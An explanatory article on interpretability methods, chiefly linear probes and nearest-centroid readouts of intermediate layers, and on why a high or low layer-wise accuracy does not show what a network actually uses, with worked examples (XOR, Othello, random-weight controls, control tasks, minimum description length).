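# Linear probes and nearest-centroid readouts on intermediate layers: what a decodable class signal shows about how a network makes its predictions

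## Layers, activations and the question a readout is meant to answer

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps called layers. To study how the network arrives at its predictions, researchers use a readout, a simple rule that guesses the input's class (cat or dog, say) from the numbers the network computes at a given layer. A layer-wise accuracy curve shows how often the guess is right at each layer. Two kinds of readout are common. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on one layer's numbers without changing the network. A nearest-centroid readout averages each class's numbers at that layer and picks the class whose average is closest to the input's numbers.

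Curves of readout accuracy by layer take little compute to produce and are easy to over-interpret. A high point means that a readout can predict the class from that layer's activations. Showing that the network makes its own prediction the same way requires separate evidence.

### What a layer computes

In the simplest networks, a layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. With that function, the layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W holds the weights and b holds the constants. Each entry of h is the output of one unit, and the whole list is the layer's activation for a given input.

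For example, a very small network can take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and tell whether they differ. It has one hidden layer with two units, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The input (1, 1) produces the activation (2, 1), the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce (1, 0), and (0, 0) produces (0, 0). These activations are points in a plane. With a thousand units, they would be points in a thousand-dimensional space, where distance and direction work the same way. A readout divides that space into one region per class.

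A classifier usually ends with a linear layer, which computes one weighted sum of the last activation for each class and applies no nonlinearity to the individual sums. These sums are the class scores, or logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In the small network, the score for "differ" is the first unit minus twice the second, and the score for "same" is fixed at 0.5. The input (1, 1) gives 2 − 2 = 0 for "differ", so the network predicts "same"; (0, 1) gives 1, so it predicts "differ". A layer's native readout is the computation that takes its activation through the remaining layers to the output. Training turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum of the exponentials) and adjusts every W and b to raise the probability of the correct class on the training examples.

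Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each. Every block adds two updates to that vector. One comes from an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a small feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. After any block, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the blocks so far have added, and each block's contribution stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it.

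"The activation at layer 12" of a transformer normally means the residual stream after block 12 at one token position, which the researcher has to specify. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with typical dimensions, Gaperon, which has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and a final linear layer that produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. Gaperon predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, because only that position has access to the whole input.

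### Accuracy, and accuracy against depth

Accuracy is the share of examples that a readout assigns to the right class. It means little on the examples used to fit the readout, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise them. Reports should therefore give held-out accuracy, measured on examples not used for fitting. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, a review of such methods in neuroscience, warn that training accuracy can be high even when the recorded responses contain no information about the stimulus. They add that the held-out examples must be new in the relevant respect. A decoder that has learned to tell one cat picture from one dog picture would succeed on new recordings of retinal responses to the same two pictures, even though the retina does not separate cats from dogs as categories. A test for category information must therefore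 use pictures of different cats and dogs.

Held-out accuracy must still be compared with a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The most basic comparison is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of ignoring the activation and always guessing the most frequent class. If 85% of the examples belong to one class, a probe that scores 87.8% is 2.8 points above the baseline and removes less than a fifth of its errors. With ten equally common classes, the baseline is 10%, so the same score is high.

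*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports a typical curve of probe accuracy across layers for ResNet-50, an image classifier with a thousand classes and sixteen blocks. Linear probes correctly classified about 1% of held-out images from the input, 6% after the first block, 24% after the seventh, 49% after the thirteenth and 69% after the last. Accuracy fell only once, by one point, where the network shrinks its image grid and adds channels. Part of the rise may come from the measurement, because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel over the image, which left three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the last block.

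Probe accuracy often follows a different pattern across the layers of a language model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects studies in which accuracy for properties such as the sentiment of a text peaks in the middle layers and then declines, or levels off about halfway up. In one 28-layer model, probes for a range of properties, including truthfulness and sycophancy, did best at layer 15. Lee, Canby and colleagues consider it an open problem why the middle layers do better than the last ones. It may matter that ResNet-50's probes predict the same label the network outputs, whereas sentiment is at most an intermediate step in a language model's prediction of the next word.

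### Where the practice came from

Montavon, Braun and Müller carried out an early version of the whole procedure in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (2011). At each layer of a trained network, they measured the similarity of every pair of images with a Gaussian kernel, a function that is close to 1 for neighbouring activations and close to 0 for distant ones. From the table of similarities they extracted the d leading components, roughly the d main ways the images vary. They then fitted a linear model to those components alone and recorded its error. They considered a layer good if the error was low even when d was small.

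They ran this on 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 small greyscale photographs, and deeper layers gave lower error with fewer components. They also plotted error against layer with d held at 10, and found that the shape of the curve depended on the network's design. On the digits, a plain fully connected network separated the classes from its first layers on, while a convolutional network did so only in its last layers.

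The other root is the decoding of brain recordings. Since the early 2000s, neuroscientists have trained linear classifiers on patterns of measured brain activity to tell which stimulus a subject was seeing. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that neuroscientists preferred linear classifiers because a single downstream neuron that received enough of the pattern could compute the same weighted sum. Researchers therefore tend to call linearly decodable information "explicit". The argument shows only that a neuron *could* read the information, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas claim no more than that. They write that decoding "reveals the products, not the process" of brain computation.

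*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) combined the two lines of research, using an extension of kernel analysis to compare artificial networks with a late stage of the primate visual system. Alain and Bengio, who named the linear classifiers "probes", cite the 2011 paper as a similar starting point.

### Present, accessible, used

People draw three different conclusions from a high point on a layer-wise curve: that the class is *present* in the layer, that it is *accessible* to a simple readout, and that the network *uses* it.

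Presence is the weakest, requiring only that the activation carry some statistical information about the class, however tangled. In an ordinary feed-forward network, a rising curve can hardly reflect an increase in presence, because each layer is a function of the one before and, by the data processing inequality, no such step can increase the information about the class. In the small network above, the four possible inputs, if equally likely, carry 2 bits, and the hidden layer carries 1.5 because it merges (0, 1) with (1, 0). Both carry exactly 1 bit about the class. Yet no linear readout of the raw input gets more than three of the four cases right, while a linear readout of the hidden layer gets all four, so accuracy rises from 75% to 100% with no increase in information about the class. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of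 an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape.

In a transformer, the inequality applies to all token positions taken together. Attention moves information between positions, so information about the class can first reach a given position at an intermediate layer. A rise in the curve for the last token may therefore mean that the information has just arrived there, or that it was already there and has become easier to read.

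The curve measures how accessible the class information is to a stated readout, given a stated label. A class is decodable from a layer if that kind of readout predicts it on held-out data. The choice of label can greatly affect the result. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other, so the difference lies in the format of the information.

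Whether a network uses a signal depends on the part of the network between the activation and the output. The network uses the signal if changing only that signal changes the output in the predicted way. Lee and colleagues also distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and complain that the literature often conflates the two. A probe cannot show either that a network uses a signal or that it doesn't. In the small network, the output depends entirely on whether the two inputs differ, yet a linear probe on the raw input detects this poorly, so a low score does not prove that a network ignores a signal. The opposite error, taking a high score as proof of use, is more common, and the following case shows why it is wrong.

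### The disconnected unit

A network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. One of its middle layers has two units, u and v. The score for B is u and the score for A is 1 − u. The unit v is 1 for every input of class B and 0 for every input of class A, but it has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect either score. On 100 held-out inputs, 50 from each class, the network classifies 80 correctly.

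| Class | u | v | Number of inputs | Network predicts | Probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 40 | A | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | 10 | B | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | 40 | B | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 | A | B |

A linear probe trained on this layer learns the rule "predict B when v is above 0.5" and scores 100%. The nearest-centroid readout, with class averages at (0.2, 0) and (0.8, 1), also scores 100%. The network scores 80%. If we set v to 0 for every input without retraining the probe, the probe always predicts A and its accuracy falls to 50%, the majority-class baseline. The network's 100 predictions stay the same, as they would if we set v to 1,000.

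The gap between 100% and 80% is incidental. If u were right about all 100 inputs, the probe and the network would agree on every example, and the output would still not depend on v.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the same kind. Its network adds three digits i, j and k. One unit holds i + j, another i + j + k and another k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Overwriting the first unit with 9, its value for the input (4, 5, 6), leaves the output at 6, whereas a network that computed i + j and then added k would output 12. A probe still recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, which someone who expected the network to add in two steps might mistake for confirmation.

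Both networks are contrived. Training would tend to give a unit as informative as v some outgoing weight, because that would reduce the error. The examples show that a probe can score perfectly using information the network doesn't use. How often trained networks leave such information unused is an empirical question, but common architectures allow this. ResNet-50's final linear layer maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000 scores, so the last activation can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. In a transformer, whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there by default, whether or not a later block uses it. A probe trained on either activation can use all of it, because the probe is trained only to predict the correct labels, regardless of how the rest of the network uses the same numbers.

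## The linear probe: definition and what its accuracy measures

A linear probe has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier. It takes the activation h of one layer, computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. Fitting the probe means finding the W and b that minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of the correct class) over the fitting examples. If a probe gives two classes scores of 2 and 0, the softmax produces probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The loss on that example is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

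The network's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained, so a researcher can compute the activations once, store them and reuse them. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but read about 6,000 stored examples a second from disk.

Freezing the network also makes the probe easy to fit. For an example of class y, the loss is log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − s_y, where s = Wh + b. The first term is convex in the scores and the second is linear. Because h is fixed, the scores are linear in W and b, so the loss is convex in W and b, and any local minimum is also a global one. Two researchers who fit the same activations with the same settings should therefore reach the same loss, and a gap between two layers cannot come from an unlucky starting point. A probe with a hidden layer loses this guarantee. Alain and Bengio mentioned this drawback when they called such probes premature.

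A convex loss may still have no minimum. If a probe can separate the classes perfectly at some layer, doubling all of that probe's weights always lowers the loss, so the fit never converges. The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, uses one probe per layer with a penalty on squared weights, allows up to 10,000 iterations, and counts an experimental condition as failed if any layer's probe does not converge.

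### Layers too large to probe whole

Layers in image networks often output hundreds of thousands of numbers. One activation in Inception v3, an image classifier with a thousand classes, has 426,320 entries, so a linear probe there would need about 426 million weights. It would be slow to fit and could memorise the examples used to fit it.

Alain and Bengio shrank layers in two ways. For ResNet-50 they averaged each channel, which keeps how strongly a pattern appears but discards where it appears. For Inception v3 they used the same 1,000 randomly chosen entries for every image. This kept a quarter of a layer with 4,000 entries but less than 0.25% of the largest layer. They acknowledged that this favoured the small layers and said they had found no fair solution. However, 13 of their 17 probe positions had more than 100,000 entries, so those were roughly comparable with each other.

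The averaging may have shaped the ResNet-50 curve at the fourteenth block, which had the largest improvement over the previous block, ten points. The number of channels doubles there from 1,024 to 2,048, so the probe also received twice as many input values.

### The first probing experiments

In 2016, Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after every operation in a small convolutional network for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST), an approach that later work followed. Before training, when the weights were random, probe error fell from 8% to 2% along the network, mostly at the first nonlinear function. Random features can evidently help a linear classifier, so later researchers use untrained networks as a control. After training, the error fell at almost every operation.

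Alain and Bengio found it surprising that probe error on ResNet-50 also fell so steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The training loss directly favors linearly separable classes only at the last layer, so any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

In another experiment, Alain and Bengio used probes to find a fault. They built a network of 128 fully connected layers, far too deep to train normally on digits, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network then trained successfully, but probes showed that the first half still carried no useful class signal after 2,000 training batches, even though its weights were not zero. The network's loss would not have shown this. Alain and Bengio concluded that the first half was unused, which is plausible, but a low probe score alone does not establish it. Removing the first half and measuring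 the error again would have tested this directly.

Researchers still use probes this way. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) compares two designs for networks built from logic gates. With random wiring, probe accuracy on small colour photographs stops improving after the early layers and then slowly falls. In a redesigned network, where every layer also has direct access to the input, probe accuracy rises steadily. The paper introduces these probes as a measure of "the information contained in intermediate representations", but its next sentence describes their accuracy as reflecting linear separability. Information and linear separability are different quantities, and one can increase while the other decreases.

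### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

If a network computes an activation h₂ from the previous activation h₁, then h₂ cannot contain more information about the class Y than h₁ does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y; h₂) ≤ I(Y; h₁), where I is Shannon's mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It holds because anyone who has h₁ can compute h₂, and so can make any guess that h₂ supports. Probe accuracy usually rises with depth even though mutual information with the class cannot.

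The small network described earlier, which tells whether two binary inputs differ, shows how both can be true. Its task is known as exclusive or, or XOR. Suppose that a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b were positive whenever the inputs differ and negative whenever they match. The four cases would require:

- (0, 1): w₂ + b > 0
- (1, 0): w₁ + b > 0
- (0, 0): b < 0
- (1, 1): w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so no linear readout gets all four cases right.

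Some lines get three of the four cases right, but a probe fitted by minimising cross-entropy does worse. With all weights at zero, the probe gives every input a probability of 0.5. Raising w₁ slightly from zero lowers the loss on (1, 0) and raises it equally on (1, 1), and the same cancellation happens for w₂ and b. The loss therefore has zero gradient there, and because it is convex, that point is its minimum. The fitted probe outputs 0.5 for every input, which is no better than chance.

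The hidden layer produces three points, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The network's score for "differ" minus its score for "same" is −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 at these points, so the sign gives the class every time. At the input, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. The hidden layer maps both "differ" corners to (1, 0), which lies to one side of the line through the two "same" points.

*Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (Safaai, Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar result in trained networks whose artificial neurons have branches, like the dendrites of biological neurons. In one task, the network saw a handwritten character, numbered 0 to 46, together with a cue. The correct answer was the character's number plus a shift set by the cue, wrapping round at 47. In the first layer, linear probes beat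 a shuffled-label baseline by 71.9 percentage points for the character and 96.9 for the cue, but by only 3.3 for the answer. In the second layer, they beat it by 71.4 points for the answer. The character and cue together determine the answer, so the first layer already held nearly all the information needed. But a linear score can only add a contribution from the character to one from the cue, and as with XOR, no such sum picks out the character-cue pairs that give a particular answer.

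In language models, total information is even less useful for distinguishing layers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer language model, after random initialisation and ordinary training, gives different prompts different activations at the last token with probability 1. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. Every layer therefore contains full information about any label that depends only on the text, whatever a probe's accuracy there. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, and does not establish how hard it is to extract a given label.

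Measuring total information directly is also difficult. Safaai and colleagues estimated how much class information each layer of their five-layer networks carried. The estimates rose from the first layer to the last, although the data processing inequality implies that the true information cannot increase. The rise shrank when they used more examples, and they treated it as an artefact of the estimator.

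### Information that a given readout can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a kind of information that can grow from layer to layer. In the paper's example, an encrypted message in principle carries as much information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But it carries almost none for a reader who cannot break the code, so decrypting it creates information that this reader can use.

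The definition starts with a family V of permitted readouts, such as all linear probes. The family must include readouts that ignore the activation, so that having an activation never makes prediction worse. Then:

- H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average −log₂(probability of the correct class) that any readout in V can achieve from h.
- H_V(Y) is the lowest value that readouts in V can achieve while ignoring h.
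- The usable information is I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

If V contains every possible readout, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, H_V(Y | h) is the lowest cross-entropy a probe can reach, so a researcher can estimate usable information by subtracting the probe's held-out loss from the loss of a constant guess. For XOR, the constant guess has a loss of 1 bit. The best linear probe on the input also has a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information there is 0 bits. At the hidden layer, the probe's loss approaches 0 as its weights grow, so the usable information is 1 bit. Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit at both the input and the hidden layer.

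Accuracy is a coarser summary of the same fit, so a layer-wise accuracy curve can show two layers as equal when their usable information differs. For example, with two equally common classes, the probes on two layers could each be right 90% of the time. If the first probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to its guess on every input, its average loss is 0.47 bits and the usable information is 0.53 bits. If the second assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class on 80% of inputs and 0.5 to each class on the rest, its average loss is 0.2 bits and the usable information is 0.8 bits.

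Usable information depends on V, so comparing two sources makes sense only if their readouts are comparable. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) tested a claim based on such a comparison. Some researchers had found that probes predicted physical properties better from the activations of video-generating models than from the models' inputs or outputs, and had concluded that the models "know more than they show". Ghorbani studied models that generate human movement by gradually removing noise. At each step, such a model computes an estimate of the finished movement from its activations and a few known inputs, so a probe may do better on the activations only because the information is easier to extract there. Once Ghorbani tuned both readouts with equal care, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved predictions of balance and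 flight by at most 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The one clear exception was the downward acceleration of bodies in mid-jump, where one model's activations added about 0.08 early in the process, but this advantage faded as predictions from the estimate improved.

### How the choice of readout changes the curve

In the Othello network, the curve depends on the readout as well as the label. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, added the "mine or yours" labels to the comparison. All three columns of accuracies below come from the same activations. Always guessing the most likely state of each square gives 61.8% accuracy.

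| Layer | Black, white or empty: linear probe (%) | Black, white or empty: probe with a hidden layer (%) | Mine, yours or empty: linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The first column of accuracies suggests that the network stops working out the board after one layer, while the other two suggest that it keeps refining the board in later layers. XOR again explains the difference. A stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Unlike a linear probe, a probe with a hidden layer can combine these two facts itself. The nonlinear probe's extra 24 points may therefore come from a step the probe computes, and its score does not show whether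 the network also computes that step.

The readout can also change which of two networks scores higher. Safaai and colleagues compared two rules by which a branch combines its inputs. One subtracts inhibition from excitation, and the other, called shunting, uses inhibition to divide the response. They tried 121 ways of splitting connections between excitation and inhibition, and trained each network with either a linear readout or a small nonlinear one. Shunting had the higher mean accuracy in 70 of the 121 cases with the linear readout, but in only 28 with the nonlinear one. Because each network was trained jointly with its readout, the activations also differed between the two readout conditions.

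The effect was milder on frozen networks, where only the probe varied. With the total fixed at 50 connections per branch, shunting's lead under a linear probe ranged from −1.0 to +2.6 points, depending on the split. Nonlinear probes added 0.2 to 1.9 points. They helped shunting more in most cases, but not where excitation dominated, so they changed the size of the lead without clearly reversing it.

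Linear and nonlinear probes often give similar results. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of models trained on DNA, compares the two for 11 models on 13 tasks. On a correlation measure with a maximum of 1, nonlinear probes scored 0.011 higher on average. The largest change for any model was 0.052, which did not alter that model's rank. In *Refit the Probe*, a probe with a hidden layer improved on the linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers of interest.

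A richer family of probes can do worse than a linear one. If V contains all linear probes and others, its best readout must be at least as good as the best linear one, but a researcher has to find that readout from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks as examples accumulate. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) shows richer probes doing worse in practice, with 300 examples and 72 combinations of model and setting. It scores probes by how often they rank a random positive example above a random negative one. The median score was 0.015 lower for a small neural network than for the linear probe, and 0.068 lower for a kernel method. The neural network was ahead by more than 0.005 in only four of the 72 combinations.

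Linear probes remain the default partly for this reason and partly because a sufficiently powerful probe can succeed through its own computation, whatever the layer contains, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out.

### What a low score does not show

A low score means that one kind of readout, fitted on a certain number of examples, predicted one label poorly from the activations it received. The layer may lack information about the class or hold it in a form the readout cannot use. The researcher may also have removed the information by averaging activations, chosen an unsuitable label or used too few examples. A drop in accuracy, including one at the final layer, has the same possible explanations.

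A low score also does not show that the network cannot use the signal. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, and replaced its usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network answered about 95% of held-out problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations was right on about 20%. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

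Saurez and colleagues argue that standard transformers favour linear formats because their output layer and parts of their attention steps read activations linearly. This gives some reason to expect linear probes to work on signals that those parts read. The reason is weaker for signals that only the feed-forward steps use, because those steps apply a nonlinear function to what they read.

The video model Wan 2.1 works on a compressed version of each clip. A linear probe on this version performed at chance in predicting whether the clip was physically plausible, and researchers took this as the main evidence that the compressed version did not carry that information. Ghorbani first computed how much each small region changed from one frame to the next, a fixed nonlinear step that requires no training. A linear readout of the result then picked the plausible clip from a pair 78% of the time.

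## What a high score can owe to the probe or the data

Researchers often take a high probe score to mean that the layer "represents" the class, in other words that the network has learned to mark it there. Other explanations can produce the same score, and each calls for its own control:

- The probe may have enough weights to fit any labels at all. Held-out examples guard against this.
- The input and the architecture may make the class readable before any training. Probing the same network with random weights measures how far they do.
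- The probe may have memorised a label for each recurring item, such as a word. A control task with arbitrary labels shows how easily it could.
- The label may coincide with some other property of the data. Separating the two takes data in which they come apart.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. Take N points in d dimensions and give each one of two labels, which allows 2^N labellings. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin separates perfectly is then, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states the theorem,

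S(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

The formula comes from adding points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the first N points extends to the next point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating boundary can pass through the new point, and forcing the boundary through that point reduces the dimension by one. So S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1), and starting from the two labellings of a single point gives the sum above.

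A constant term, such as the b in a probe, counts as one extra dimension. The corners of a square have two coordinates each, so d = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. The two exceptions are XOR and its opposite.

Dividing S(N, d) by 2^N gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. For 8,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Gaperon's residual stream, that means at most 4,095 heads in 7,999 tosses. The expected number is 3,999.5 with a standard deviation of 44.7, so 4,095 is more than two standard deviations above it, and the probability is about 98%. A probe could therefore almost certainly reach 100% accuracy on 8,000 randomly labelled training examples, which makes training accuracy uninformative in this setting.

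The change from easy to impossible is abrupt, with the probability falling from 50% at 8,192 points to about 1% at 8,400. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) puts the threshold at twice the dimension.

Real activations often violate general position. If all 8,000 lay in a 1,000-dimensional subspace, the theorem would apply with d = 1,000, and a random labelling would almost never be separable. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) extends Cover's counting to such data. A layer's width is therefore only a rough guide to what a probe can fit, but a researcher can check by fitting the probe to shuffled labels.

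Held-out accuracy removes this problem, because a probe fitted to coin-toss labels averages 50% on new coin-toss labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) includes such a check for an attention probe, a richer readout that learns which tokens to weigh. The probe predicted the multiple-choice answer that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, would eventually give. It scored 88% with the real labels, compared with 32% for a linear probe. With random labels it scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its lead over the linear probe did not come from memorising individual examples. But this test is easy to pass, because nothing learned from random labels can carry over to new ones.

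Reporting the accuracy of the best layer can inflate the score, because some layers score higher by chance. If 40 layers held no signal and a researcher tested an independent two-class probe on 200 examples at each, the best would still score about 58% on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but a researcher who reports the best layer's accuracy should choose the layer on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another.

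### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content. They deliberately did not correct for testing many spots at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. A simple probe on its activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

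A network with random weights still responds to its input. Each word has its own vector, and the random layers blend those vectors without erasing the differences between them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features in three language models and in copies with random weights. The random copies scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained models 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random copies' scores to similarities between input vectors that survive the random layers.

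*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports a case where probing an untrained network showed that high probe scores did not depend on training. The trained network, SynFlowNet, designs molecules and was rewarded for drug-likeness during training. Linear probes could read drug-likeness and ten other chemical properties from its activations. Probes for all eleven properties did about as well on an untrained network of the same architecture, and the scores for drug-likeness differed by less than 0.005. The information came from the description of the atoms and the way the architecture combines them.

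Subtracting the random network's score estimates how much training made the class easier to read, but only for the weights that were randomised. In *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), an untrained sentence encoder did very well on probes for linguistic properties, but its input word vectors were already trained. Subtracting its score therefore isolates the effect of training the layers above the word vectors. Randomising the word vectors too would isolate the effect of training the whole network, and reinitialising only one block would isolate the effect of training that block.

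The subtraction also assumes that both probes succeed in the same way, but *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) gives evidence that they may not. Probes identified neighbouring words better from untrained encoders than from trained ones, but with fewer training examples, their scores on grammatical labels fell much more sharply for the untrained encoders. Given enough examples, a probe can learn many grammatical labels by memorising which words they go with, and an untrained network suits that approach. Two layers may therefore differ even when their probes score equally.

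A difference of zero also doesn't show that the trained network ignores the property. SynFlowNet may well rely on chemical information that its architecture supplies without training.

### Memorising word by word

Held-out sentences do not stop a probe from memorising words, because new sentences consist mostly of words that the probe has already seen. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how far a probe could get by this route. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Play" might become an adverb in every sentence. The control labels carry no grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising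 each word and recalling its arbitrary tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the other more than a million, and the extra weights raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the control tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% and real accuracy only to 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during fitting, was the most popular remedy for over-large probes but didn't reliably help.

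Hewitt and Liang then compared layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that the first layer's small lead in accuracy might come from word identity, which is easier to read there. The probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network as on the second layer, with 96.3% on real tags, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

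A control has to test for the specific shortcut a researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of about 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they were detecting more than position.

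A weakness of selectivity as a measure of layers is that it rises when the control task gets harder, even if the real task gets no easier. Control accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the real score comes from memorising, since a probe that could memorise words may still have learned grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that using random labels does not keep the relevant information out of the layer. Its method prompts the language model for the tag instead of training a classifier on the activations. The method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. A control task is easier when the layer clearly encodes word identity.

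### Charging for the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A good probe shortens the message, because labels it predicts confidently take almost no bits to send. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to send it.

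Their online code makes the sender pay through the learning process. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels and use it to encode the next block, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

Here pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. Suppose we send 1,000 labels from two classes in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. At one layer the successive probes use 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits per label, so the total is 100 + 20 + 20 + 60 = 200 bits. At another layer they use 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 bits per label, and the total is 370 bits. The last probe does equally well at both layers, but at the second it needed more examples to reach that level.

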